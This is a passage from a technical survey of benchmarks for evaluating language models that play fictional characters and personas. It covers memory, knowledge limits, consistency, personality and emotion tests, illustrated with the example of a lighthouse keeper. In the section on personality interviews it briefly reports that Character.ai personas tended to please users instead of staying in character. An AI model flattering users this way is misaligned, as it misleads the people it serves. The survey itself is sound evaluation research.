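These shares don't predict how often users will see a failure. A boundary question targets a likely weakness, and most users of a historical character will never ask it about computers. Direct questions can also miss failures that users would see. Hester might say she distrusts steamships when asked about them, then suggest a steamer trip an hour later when nobody has raised the subject.

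### The 15-word limit

The standard prompt for general-purpose models limits each reply to 15 words. The Chinese version allows 15 characters, which is usually shorter. Zhou and colleagues did not use this prompt for models built for role-play, such as CharacterGLM.

The 15-word limit suits Hester, whose "Loud. Lamp stayed lit" takes four words, but it would be much harder on a preacher who talks in long, winding sentences. It also makes the top grade for a model-written behaviour question hard to reach, since few replies that short can fit in gestures, rhetorical references and plenty of information. But a short reply has less room for a contradiction or a modern word. The limit could raise or lower scores overall, so comparisons between general-purpose and role-play models partly reflect the difference in prompts.

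Some of the published replies are far longer than the limit. The ancient Chinese official's answer about computers, for example, is 44 words long in English. The example doesn't name the model, so it is unclear whether a general-purpose model exceeded the limit or a role-play model was never given one. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving every model the finished product's reply length.

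### Multiple choice, interviews and staged dialogues

SocialBench, a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions. A version for Hester might offer "Gladly, I love a steamer" and "Not by steamer" as answers to the wedding invitation. Every question tests the trait it is meant to test, and a computer can mark the answers without a judge. But recognising Hester's reply is easier than writing it, and the format can't show when a model makes her too talkative.

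Zhou and colleagues had people chat with ten models and rate them. CharacterBench's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ranking, compared with 0.38 for SocialBench. SocialBench's multiple-choice format probably doesn't fully explain its lower correlation, because CharacterEval, which scores written replies, reached only 0.21.

In a single-turn interview, the model writes a reply to each question without any continuing conversation. PersonaGym works this way, and InCharacter, another 2024 benchmark, turns psychological questionnaires into interview questions. Interviews cost little and are easy to repeat with a new model, but a direct question makes it obvious which trait to display. Chained questions, which each build on the last answer, are a harder test of the character.

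In *RAIDEN Benchmark* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), annotators held whole conversations with characters and tested particular dimensions at different stages. An annotator talking to Hester might ask about her fall early on, then return to it after a long talk about fishing. The dataset has more than 40,000 utterances across 135 characters. Evaluators compare replies from two models instead of grading one alone, which should make small differences easier to see. This method tests specific dimensions while keeping the flow of a conversation, but it needs people to hold the conversations.

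### Scenes and virtual worlds

An evaluation can prompt the character with a story instead of a question. CoSER, from 2025, has models act out multi-character scenes from novels. If Daniel came home and said he had taken a job on a steamer, Hester would have to react without being asked for her opinion.

If a scene comes from a published book, the model may have been trained on the book and repeat what the character does in it. *CharacterBox* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) therefore used five existing scenes and five new ones for each of ten novels and scripts. Language models wrote the new scenes, refined them and rejected those that fell short on qualities such as coherence and detail.

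CharacterBox is a text-based virtual world with two to four characters per scene. When a character acts, a separate model, the narrator, decides which character is most affected. That character responds, and the narrator decides the outcome and updates the characters and their surroundings. The model under test plays every character in the scene, so a weak model also has weak partners to respond to.

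Wang and colleagues compare this with simpler formats, using the example of Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, facing a fire-breathing enemy. In a multiple-choice test, he chooses between a flying somersault and water from the vase of Guanyin, a bodhisattva. In a dialogue, he and his enemy trade threats. In CharacterBox, he fights, the flames drive him back, and he realises that he needs Guanyin's help. The virtual world shows what he does as well as what he says. But in this example the narrator writes his retreat and realisation, so part of the character's behaviour comes from a model that isn't being tested.

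### Borrowed histories

In CharacterBench, a model usually continues a conversation in which a paid worker, a novelist or another model wrote the character's earlier lines. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* that the resulting score partly measures those lines. If Hester has already spoken ten short, dry sentences, a model can imitate them without paying much attention to her profile, and it may also gush if an earlier model made her gush.

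They tested this on five real conversations, each more than 20 turns long. They kept the user's messages and the events of the plot, but rewrote the character's side in a polished version and a duller, more repetitive one. Four models then wrote the character's next reply at 20 points in each conversation. None of these replies went back into the conversation, so every point was a separate test. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.5 gave these average scores:

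| Model | After polished history | After dull history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |

The judge might have given replies higher scores just because they followed good writing. To check, the researchers kept the replies the same and swapped the histories that the judge saw. Replies written after dull histories scored 4.30 with their own history and only 3.85 with the polished one, probably because the contrast made them look worse. So seeing a polished history did not raise the judge's scores, and the history had changed what the models wrote.

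The order of the models barely changed. Claude and Gemini swapped places, but they were only 0.01 apart after the dull histories. With five conversations, this is limited evidence that borrowed histories spoil rankings. It is stronger evidence that a score isn't a fixed property of a model, since DeepSeek lost more than half a point when only the character's earlier lines changed. A borrowed history also can't show whether a model would stay consistent with details it invented itself, because the model hasn't had a chance to invent any.

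Fixed histories are still useful because every model gets the same test and the evaluator knows exactly which earlier line a memory question is about.

### Simulated users

If a language model plays the user, the model under test can write the character's side from the beginning. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) first generates a user to suit the character, then lets the two talk for ten turns and scores the whole session. In its example, a character ends every reply to a distressed user with a question. Each reply looks engaging when read alone, but the full conversation shows that the character is following a formula and ignoring how the user feels.

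To check the scoring, three annotators talked with five models for 50 turns at a time and rated them. On interactive ability, the scores for whole sessions matched the annotators' ordering of pairs of models 83% of the time. Scoring one turn at a time instead reduced agreement to 20%. Guessing would give 50%, so the turn-by-turn scores tended to rank the model the annotators preferred below the other. The exact percentages are uncertain because five models make only ten pairs.

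In DynSess's main comparison of models, most tests still begin partway through a conversation, after up to 50 turns generated with a pool of other models. The model that plays the user, Doubao-1.5-pro-character, is also one of the models compared and wrote some of the earlier turns, which might give it an advantage.

PALATE, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, starts every conversation with the character's fixed opening line and uses simulated users based on real people. Five volunteers sent a total of 5,133 messages in role-play conversations and rated their satisfaction as they went. The researchers trained a separate simulator on each volunteer's messages and decisions about when to leave. Each simulator then had two conversations with every combination of 16 models and ten characters, for a total of 1,600 conversations.

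The training made the simulated users more realistic. When a judge model had to tell a volunteer's real message from a simulated one, it picked the wrong one 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was wrong 18% of the time when the simulated message came from an untrained model told to play the user. Untrained models tend to write like novelists or assistants and are unusually patient, so they may test a character less severely than a person would.

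No model came first for all five simulated users. Qwen3-Max scored highest for one of them and near the bottom for another. Five people can't represent the users of a companion app. All five also produced the training data by talking to the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so their simulators may behave less realistically with characters that respond very differently.

Free conversation also brings back the original problem, because a simulated user may never raise the subject under test.

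### A tester inside the scene

*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the judge join the scene and create the situation it needs. In a life-simulation game, the judge plays one member of a family of five and tests the others on 32 criteria, such as whether a character carries out a simple request. It studies the scene, plans an approach and acts it out, perhaps by asking for a cup of coffee. Then it watches whether the character agrees and brings the coffee. If it doesn't have enough evidence for a pass or a fail, it tries something else.

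The researchers compared this judge with two that could only read records of ordinary play. One read the whole record at once, and the other could search it.

| Judge | Reached a verdict | Reached a verdict on conflict | Agreed with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 56% | 19% | 33% |
| Searches the record | 54% | 22% | 40% |
| Takes part in the scene | 92% | 100% | 70% |

Families in the game seldom quarrel unprompted, so the judges that only read the records had little evidence. The gap in agreement is partly due to the gap in verdicts, because a judge that reached no verdict counted as disagreeing with the human label. Memory remained difficult even for the judge in the scene, which agreed with people on only 33% of those cases. It could create a quarrel when it needed one, but to judge memory it had to find the right event in a long history and decide whether the character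 should remember it.

A judge that takes part can also give the answer away. Playing Daniel, it could say that he has been offered work on a steamer and wait for Hester's reaction. If it said, "You've always hated steamers, Mother," she would only have to agree. Ryu and colleagues added a check that rejects any approach in which the judge supplies the answer or performs the desired behaviour itself. They also look at what characters do afterwards, since actions are harder to prompt by accident than words.

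Because the judge adapts to each character, one model may face harder situations than another. An evaluator who wants to rank models could use such a judge to find situations that cause failures, then turn the best of them into fixed tests used for every model.

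## Testing memory, knowledge and fidelity to the profile

Memory, knowledge and fidelity to the profile are easier to score than warmth or charm because an evaluator can look up the right answers. The conversation records where Hester fell, her profile lists her son's trade, and an encyclopedia gives the date radio broadcasts began. But a model that plays a character poorly can still pass if the questions are easy, and a reply that looks wrong may be a sensible thing for the character to say.

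### Interrogating a persona

When the questions in a test are unrelated, a model can answer each one by finding the right line in its profile. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, based on principles from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police. The report describes three ways to expose a false identity: asking questions that follow from the suspect's own answers, confronting the suspect with outside facts, and asking for the same story more than once.

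PICon tests personas that stand in for real people, such as simulated patients and survey respondents. The tester doesn't need the profile, so PICon also works on commercial services that keep their profiles private. Language models run the session in three stages.

1. **Opening.** The questioner asks ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, about basics such as birth year, occupation and children.
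2. **Chained questions.** The questioner asks 40 more, each building on the persona's earlier answers. A second model picks out claims about real places and organisations. The questioner searches the web for these and asks the persona to confirm that the search found the right thing.
3. **Retest.** The questioner asks the ten opening questions again.

In the paper's example, a persona says it is a full-time professor at UC Berkeley who taught a course called CS 161. The questioner finds a computer security course with that code, and the persona confirms that this is the one. When asked whether the job is full-time or part-time, the persona then says part-time. In the retest, it also gives a different birth year and number of children.

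Chained questions can also expose contradictions that involve several statements. Suppose Hester says she married at 40, Daniel was born a year after the wedding, and he has fished for cod for thirty years. No two of these statements conflict, but Hester is 58, so Daniel is about 17 and can't have fished for thirty years. In a real case from the study, a persona named its spouse, said the spouse had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. A checker that compares replies two at a time would miss both errors.

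### The three consistency scores

Internal consistency combines two measures. Cooperativeness is the share of turns in which the persona gives a substantive reply. The non-contradiction rate is the share of later turns in which it doesn't contradict anything it has already said. If *T* is the number of turns and *f* is the turn with the first substantive reply, the formulas are:

cooperativeness = substantive replies / *T*

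non-contradiction = 1 − contradicting replies / (*T* − *f*)

internal consistency = 2 × cooperativeness × non-contradiction / (cooperativeness + non-contradiction)

The last formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart. Suppose a persona gives 40 substantive replies in 50 turns and contradicts itself in 10% of the turns that count. Its cooperativeness is 0.8 and its non-contradiction rate is 0.9, so its score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / 1.7 = 0.85. An ordinary average would also be 0.85. But if the persona gave only ten substantive replies and never contradicted itself, the ordinary average would be 0.60 and the harmonic mean 0.33.

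The formula penalises evasion because a persona that always says "I'd rather not say" can't contradict itself. Without the penalty, it would get a perfect score while giving researchers no data. Evasive replies also lower the contradiction rate, since they count as turns without a contradiction. Two contradictions in ten real answers is a rate of 20%, but over 49 turns it is about 4%.

This penalty is more appropriate for a survey respondent than for Hester, who might well answer a personal question with "Never you mind." The real people in the study also held back at times, giving substantive replies in 86% of turns. For a reserved character, an evaluator should report cooperativeness and non-contradiction separately.

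External consistency is the harmonic mean of coverage and the non-refutation rate. Coverage is the share of turns that contain at least one claim that can be checked on the web. The non-refutation rate is the share of confirmed claims in each turn that the evidence doesn't refute, averaged across turns. If the persona says that the search found the wrong thing, the non-refutation rate leaves out that claim, but coverage still counts it. A persona can therefore escape refutation by disowning what it said. The Consistent LLM personas disowned 69% of their claims, compared with 18% for people, and had a perfect non-refutation rate.

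Retest consistency, the simplest score, is the fraction of opening questions that get the same answer the second time.

### Eight groups of personas and 63 people

Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight groups. The Character.ai personas were real public figures. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM are models given extra training to play personas. The other five groups all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, with the persona described in a prompt or in retrieved text. For comparison, 63 people did the same kind of interview in a chat window, answering as themselves.

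| Group | Cooperativeness | Non-contradiction | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
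| Twin 2K 500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group matched people on all three scores, though Character.ai scored higher than people on external consistency because its personas made so many checkable claims, and two groups scored higher on the retest. People scored much higher on internal consistency, mostly because they answered the questions rather than evading them. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, so they would have scored higher on internal consistency if evasion didn't count.

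People contradicted themselves in about 6% of turns, so an evaluator shouldn't expect a convincing persona to avoid contradictions entirely. This figure is a rough baseline because the participants were mostly in their 20s to 40s and disproportionately Korean.

Character.ai's personas gave matching answers to fewer than half of the retest questions, even though their first answers were still in the conversation. A persona in one of the three weakest groups changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944. The length of the conversation isn't the only cause, because answers also changed when Kim and colleagues asked the same basic questions in a fresh conversation. Character.ai's answers matched the original ones 55% of the time and Consistent LLM's 31%, compared with 92% for DeepPersona.

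The two specially trained models came last on internal consistency. This is weak evidence against training, because they are also built on different underlying models from the one the five prompted groups share.

A low score can have two different causes. In a smaller experiment, the questioner asked one persona from each group about a single topic for the whole session. The Twin 2K 500 persona stopped giving useful answers about its occupation, and its internal consistency fell from 0.63 to 0.11. The Character.ai persona kept talking about its education but made up details and then contradicted them, so its score fell from 0.75 to 0.49. A developer would need to make the first persona more forthcoming and give the second more facts.

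### Contradictions and false alarms

In one of the study's transcripts, a persona calls itself a retired school librarian and later says it works at an elementary school in Mississippi. The researchers count this as a contradiction, and it probably is. But retired people sometimes go back to work, so a careful tester would ask a follow-up question before scoring it.

The retest produced clearer false alarms. Some people replied "I already answered that" when they heard an opening question again, and the judge model marked this reply as inconsistent. Hester might say the same. A tester can avoid the problem by rewording the question or having another character ask it.

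A web check can also mislead, because a local bus route that no website mentions may still be real. By contrast, one persona plainly made up the address of a tour company website that did not exist. PICon leaves claims like the bus route out of the score. It also leaves out fictional characters, so an evaluator who wanted to use it for Hester would have to replace the web search with a check against her profile and the history of her period.

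### Remembering what an event meant

A long conversation can contain more than a model can use well, so some developers have a second model take notes and give the character only the relevant ones. Most of these systems record neutral facts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Insights*, argue that the notes should also record what the facts mean to the character. If the user tells Hester that he has taken a job on the Portland steamer, a neutral note would record the job, and a second note, from her point of view, might say that he has trusted his life to a boiler.

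Their system, DualMem, stores both kinds of note. It processes the conversation in chunks, writing down the facts and then adding interpretations, each linked to the facts it is based on. The researchers also trained it to leave the interpretation blank when there is too little evidence.

RoleMemo is a set of artificial conversations with 20,244 questions, built to test such systems. One persona is an advocate of fairness within families. A long conversation reveals, at separate points, that the user works late to pay for tuition and that the family gives assets to a sibling. The user then asks, "Why am I so exhausted?" The expected answer is that the overtime is subsidising the sibling's luxury. To reach it, the model must combine both facts with the persona's views on families.

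The researchers compared DualMem with eight systems that mainly store facts. For each question, they checked whether the ten most relevant notes contained the facts and the interpretation needed to answer it. GPT-5.1 then scored the character's replies from 1 to 5. Mem0 was the strongest of the eight.

| System | Facts found | Interpretations found | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored notes | not applicable | not applicable | 3.76 |
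| Mem0 | 74% | 36% | 4.00 |
| DualMem | 77% | 73% | 4.16 |

DualMem found only slightly more facts than Mem0 but twice as many interpretations. The improvement in the replies was modest and depended on both the interpretations and training. DualMem scored 4.01 without the interpretations and 4.02 without training.

GPT-5.1 provided the reward signal for training DualMem, so the system may have learned what GPT-5.1 in particular scores highly. Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the same scores on a sample of 200 questions, which makes this less likely. The recall figures are less fair to the other systems, because those systems weren't designed to write interpretations and DualMem was trained on the same kind of data.

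A wrong fact is easier to identify than a wrong interpretation. In one RoleMemo example, a counsellor is asked why Ms. Zhang has been avoiding community activities. Earlier in the conversation, it came up that she had missed choir because of tuberculosis treatment and that her neighbours had been avoiding her. RoleMemo's answer is that she fears stigma. With no notes, the counsellor made up a claim that Ms. Zhang talks to herself at the TV. With one of the fact-based systems, the counsellor said that she might still be recovering from tuberculosis. RoleMemo treats this second answer as a failure of interpretation, but the facts support it quite well. RoleMemo also warns that these systems may make confident psychological statements without enough evidence.

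*PsyMem* (Cheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler distinction between correctness and rationality. A correct reply uses the stored information accurately, and a rational one uses it in a way that makes sense in the conversation. Suppose the user asks Hester what she thinks of his sister's plans. "Wedding's Sunday, isn't it?" is incorrect, because he said Saturday. "I recall you told me something about her" isn't false, but it is too vague to be a rational use of memory. Cheng and colleagues also added irrelevant memories to the training data so that their model would learn to ignore them. A tester can add them too, and mark Hester down if she brings up the wedding when the user asks about the tide, even if she remembers the details correctly.

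### Knowing too little and knowing too much

A character can fail a knowledge test by knowing too little or too much. Hester knows too little if she can't explain how to trim a lamp, and too much if she mentions radio. A single accuracy score doesn't show which fault occurred, and fixing one can make the other worse.

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested both faults with characters fixed at one moment in their story. If Hester's profile placed her on Monday, the day before her fall, a question about her bad leg should puzzle her. This is a harder test than asking about radio, because the fall is part of her own life. With a famous character, the model has probably been trained on the whole story and has to answer using only the part up to that moment.

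TimeChara has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Some of the general questions contain a false premise, such as that Harry joined Slytherin, when he is in Gryffindor. The table gives GPT-4o's 2024 scores on a sample of 600 questions.

| What the question tests | Example | Plain prompt | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
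| Ignorance of the future | Asking first-year Harry who his wife is | 46% | 94.5% |
| Absence from a past event | Asking Hermione whether she saw Harry get the Invisibility Cloak (she didn't) | 74% | 84% |
| Presence at a past event | Asking Ron the same question (he did) | 90% | 83% |
| General knowledge of the past | Asking second-year Harry who Dobby is | 65.5% | 68.5% |

The plain prompt gave the character's current point in the story and included an instruction not to mention anything later. GPT-4o still failed more than half of the questions about the future. In the second condition, the model first worked out when the event happened and whether the character was there, and then received a hint based on its answer. This nearly eliminated failures on questions about the future, but characters did worse on questions about events they had witnessed, because some of the hints were wrong.

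Giving GPT-4 Turbo passages from the novels raised its score for general knowledge from 59% to 72%, but lowered its score for not knowing the character's future from 46.5% to 33.5%. When the researchers supplied only passages from before the character's point in the story, the general knowledge score stayed at 72% and the score for not knowing the future rose to 50%. A developer who gives a character background documents should therefore filter them by date.

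Ahn and colleagues had the judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, rate each reply for both personality and knowledge, and it seemed to give higher personality ratings to characters who revealed more than they should have known. GPT-4o's average personality rating fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7 when the hints made its characters more cautious. If one score covers both qualities, a character may lose marks for correctly not knowing something.

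A character who repeats part of a question can seem to know too much. One TimeChara question asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took an enchanted car to school after a mishap at a station barrier, an event from his second year. In the dataset's reference answer, Harry doesn't know what the interviewer is talking about and says that he and Ron haven't tried to go through the barrier. A search for forbidden words would flag "barrier", although Harry only got the word from the question. The reply would fail if he added something the question didn't mention, such as who owned the car.

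A model that gives its character too little knowledge can seem to be role-playing well. Cheng and colleagues taught their model the limits of characters' knowledge with 800 example refusals that GPT-4o wrote for topics with no match in a character's stored memories. But a character may know about things that its memories don't include. Hester's profile never mentions bread, yet a woman of her time would know how to bake it. If she said she didn't know what bread was, a tester who only looks for modern knowledge would still give her full marks. Each question about something the character shouldn't know therefore needs to be paired with one about something ordinary that it should.

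### Acting as the character would at that point

Characters change as well as learn. Suppose a steamer rescues Daniel from a sinking boat later in Hester's story, and she begins to trust steamships. A knowledge test can check whether she knows about the rescue, but not whether it has changed how she would act.

*ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a character by asking it the same question at several points in its story. To build the test, language models read a novel and divide one change in a character into phases. Harry Potter, for example, moves from wanting to punish wrongdoers to being able to forgive them. The models then write a scenario, with the action and thought expected from the character in each phase. In one scenario, a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later. Harry should refuse if he is at an early point in the story, hesitate in the middle and accept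 near the end.

Some scenarios come from the novel, some are new situations in its world, and some move the character to another era. The main test covers 25 characters from five novels, with 1,754 scenarios. Three people reviewed the proposed changes in the characters, and the researchers kept those that at least two reviewers considered valid. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 100 for its action, its reasoning, and whether the expected reasoning would lead to that action. It also scores whether the replies from all the phases, taken together, change in the right way.

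The researchers tried six models with six kinds of background information. These were the overall scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Background information | Score |
|---|---|
| Character's name and current chapter only | 52.4 |
| TimeChara's format | 52.1 |
| Retrieved passages from the novel | 56.7 |
| Summaries of recent chapters | 57.2 |
| Format from LifeChoice, an earlier test of characters' decisions | 57.7 |
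| Description of how the character has changed so far | 62.4 |

TimeChara's format, which is designed to keep a character's knowledge within bounds, did no better than the name and chapter alone. The description of the character's changes worked best for all six models, by 2.2 to 8.4 points. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it helped by 5.2 points in new situations and 7.7 in other eras, but by only 0.5 in scenes from the novel, where the other formats can supply the relevant passage.

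Some of this advantage may be artificial. The same automated process wrote the descriptions and the expected answers, so a model given the description also received the interpretation the judge would mark it against. In a smaller experiment with three models, a description of a different character from the same novel gave two of them no benefit, so the description's content matters, not only its format. But this result doesn't show that the interpretation is the only reasonable one.

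For two of the three models, a label giving the character's current phase helped nearly as much as the full description, which was about forty times as long. A developer could try adding a line to Hester's profile, such as "Since the rescue, she has begun to trust steamers."

A single reply is often too little to reveal this kind of failure. A forgiving reply from Harry sounds in character, and the mistake only shows when the model makes him just as forgiving in the first book as in the fifth. A reply that fits a neighbouring phase may not be a mistake, though, because people change gradually. Song and colleagues therefore accept some overlap between neighbouring phases.

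Scores for single replies and scores for change over time can also move in different directions. When the researchers trained a model further by rewarding single replies, all three judge models gave those replies higher scores, but two of them gave lower scores for how accurately the character developed over the story.

### Personality interviews

A profile often lists traits as well as facts. *InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) measures these traits by interviewing the character with questions based on 14 psychological questionnaires. A questionnaire normally asks people to rate statements such as "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" from 1 to 5. InCharacter turns each statement into an open question and asks it in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. A language model then reads the answers and rates the character on each trait. It doesn't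 see the character's name, because it might otherwise rate a famous character from memory.

The researchers compared the results for 32 well-known characters with labels from people who knew them. They also had the characters fill in the questionnaires directly. These are the results for characters played by GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 as the interviewer:

| Questionnaire | Single traits correct | All of a character's traits correct |
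|---|---|---|
| Big Five, character rates itself | 63.3% | 7.3% |
| Big Five, interview | 76.6% | 31.2% |
| 16 Personalities, character rates itself | 65.6% | 21.9% |
| 16 Personalities, interview | 80.7% | 44.8% |

Each trait counts as either high or low, so guessing would get about half right. The figures for single traits are therefore less impressive than they look, and most characters still had at least one trait wrong.

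Interviews probably do better because asking for a number interrupts the role-play. In the paper's example, Zhong Li, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, gives a rating that means he strongly disagrees that he values art. In the interview, he says that art is everywhere in Liyue, his homeland, and allows people to experience deeper emotions, so the rating made the portrayal look worse than it was.

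Characters on Character.ai got only 52% to 53% of traits right, little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues found that the characters' answers sounded human but tended to please the user instead of reproducing the character. To establish the same failure in Hester, an evaluator would need to see Hester agree with everything the user says across many answers, because one friendly answer could be in character.

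The labels can also be out of date or wrong. They describe a character at one point in time, but James Bond, for example, has changed considerably over two decades of films. Before counting a mismatch as a failure, an evaluator should check that the label and the profile describe the same version of the character.

### When words and conduct diverge

Even a perfect interview only shows what a character says about itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable, then gave them a questionnaire and a behavioural test. In the test, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. An agreeable person would be more likely to change their answer. The instruction greatly raised the models' ratings of their own agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often they changed their answers. The models included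 GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

Newer models show a similar gap. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 11 small decisions, such as how many points to allocate or how much extra to pay for something. They kept only decisions related to the matching trait in people. Most of the models showed an assigned persona more consistently in questionnaires than in decisions.

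A model's questionnaire answers may differ from its decisions because it can describe a trait by repeating the profile, but to act on the trait it has to recognise when it is relevant. Yang and colleagues had models answer three questions before deciding, about what their traits were, which ones mattered in the situation, and how to act consistently with them. This reduced the gap between questionnaire answers and decisions in 12 of 13 models. However, the questions are unsuitable for a test because they remind the model of the trait that the tester wants to see unprompted.

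A gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its decisions isn't always a failure, since people don't always act on their traits either. People had a gap of 0.445 on Yang and colleagues' measure, where zero means perfect agreement. A small gap doesn't always show that a model is maintaining a persona, because a character with no personality at all would also look perfectly consistent. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had a gap of only 0.189 because its questionnaire answers and decisions were both close to neutral.

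Another reason is that every model has its own habits. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and let models play the characters from there. At each important decision, it also tested what the model would do without the character's personality and goals, given only the facts of the situation. It sorted the actions into five levels of force, from giving way to crossing a line such as theft or threats.

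In interviews during the story, the characters scored between 87 and 96 out of 100 on average. Yet the persona changed the level of force in fewer than one decision in five. In about three out of four decisions, the model's ordinary choice already suited the character. When its ordinary choice differed from the character's, it was usually more cautious. In about one decision in six, the model would hold back where the character would have pressed on. A character's interview score didn't predict how much its persona affected its choices.

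These results suggest that a correct choice may not show that the model used the profile. If Hester declines a steamer trip because her leg hurts, the model might have declined without her profile too. A better test would offer her a free and convenient passage after her leg has healed. The evaluator can run it once with the full profile and once without her views on steamships. If she refuses only with the full profile, her distrust of steamships caused the refusal.

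The evaluator should also decide in advance which choices the character could reasonably make. Zhang and colleagues allow a second level of force when the profile clearly supports it. If Hester learns that Daniel is gravely ill in Portland and only the steamer can get her there in time, she might board it after all. A tester who checks only her views on steamships would count that as a failure.

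## Testing emotion and believability

Hester's profile includes her son's trade but not how she should feel when his boat is late. She might be frightened, or furious with him for going out in fog, and a good writer could make either convincing. To score feelings, an evaluator has to compare the reply with an example, such as a line from a script, or rely on somebody's judgement. Either method can penalise a reply that suits the character.

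### Recognising, soothing and showing feelings

Rubrics for emotion often mix three abilities: recognising what the user feels, soothing the user, and showing the feeling this character would have. Suppose the user climbs to the lighthouse and says, "The wedding's off. He's left her. I've been up all night."

| Hester's reply | Recognises his feeling | Soothes him | Shows a feeling Hester would have |
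|---|---|---|---|
| "You look wretched. Sit. Kettle's on." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Oh, you poor dear! My heart is breaking! I'm always here for you!" | yes | yes | no |
| "You look wretched. Road's wet. Best start home." | yes | no | yes |
| "Good. No steamer, then." | no | no | yes |

The second reply is the most openly comforting and the least like Hester. A rubric with one score for emotion could rank it first, and a developer couldn't tell from that score that the reply was out of character.

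Each ability needs its own test. A question about how the user felt, like CharacterBench's, is enough to test recognition, as long as it describes the moment it asks about. Feelings change during a conversation, and Zhou and colleagues told the models that wrote their questions to avoid vague phrases such as "at that time".

Soothing is harder to judge from the reply alone, because it depends on the reply's effect on the user. *RLVER* (2025), a method for training empathetic chatbots, uses a simulated user with a running emotion score. After each reply, the model playing the user infers what the reply meant, whether it serves the user's purpose and hidden intention, and how the user now feels, then adjusts the score. If the user secretly wants help breaking the news to his parents, "Kettle's on" might raise his score a little, and an offer to go with him might raise it more. But the score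 tracks the user's feelings, so Hester could still score well if she gushed.

*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, by Tan, Xiong and colleagues, criticises tests of emotional support for relying on short, static dialogues. Such dialogues can miss the effects of repetition, since a line that comforts a user once may irritate them the fifth time.

Some researchers study how well models comfort users in character. *LLMs vs. Chinese Anime Enthusiasts* (2025) compares language models with human fans at playing anime characters who respond to a user's everyday troubles. Fans know how a character would offer comfort, so their replies are a better standard than a generic kind answer. *From Personas to Talks* (2025) reports that giving a model persona traits changes the mix of support strategies it uses. This is reasonable, since Hester would put the kettle on, while another character would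 ask the user to talk about his feelings. If a rubric gave credit for only one of these strategies, one character would score lower for responding in character.

To test the character's own feelings, the evaluator should create a situation instead of asking about them, because a question like "Are you frightened?" would only test whether the character can name the feeling. If the user says, "Daniel's boat isn't in," Hester might go to the window twice or snap at the user for standing in the light.

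### Comparing a character's feelings with a script

*EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the scripts of the television comedy *Friends* as its standard. Earlier researchers had labelled each line by hand as joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness or neutral. The model receives a labelled conversation that stops just before one of the six main characters speaks, then writes that character's next line and names its emotion. The short conversations give 6,510 such stopping points, each after two lines of dialogue. The longer conversations give 1,391 and average about seven lines.

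A near miss should cost less than a complete misreading, so the researchers give partial credit. They place each emotion in a space with three dimensions: how pleasant the feeling is, how energetic it is, and how much in control the person feels. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the script's emotion *i* and the model's emotion *j*, the formula for their similarity is:

similarity(*i*, *j*) = e^(−2*d*(*i*, *j*)) / sum of e^(−2*d*(*i*, *k*)) over every emotion *k* except *i*

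When the script calls for anger, a disgusted reply gets 42% of the credit and a joyful one gets 5%. The values for a neutral reply (15%) and a sad one (9%) are harder to defend, because many angry scenes would work just as well if the character were sad.

The final score, from 0 to 1, combines how often the model is right when it names an emotion with how many instances of that emotion it finds, then adjusts for partial credit. The table gives the scores for short conversations. RoleLLM and Chat-Haruhi are two methods of prompting a model to play a character.

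| Model | No character | RoleLLM | Chat-Haruhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.484 | 0.422 | 0.423 |
| Westlake-7b | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.429 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.439 | 0.397 | 0.399 |
| Doubao-character | 0.430 | 0.409 | 0.406 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.427 | 0.356 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.423 | 0.408 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.407 |

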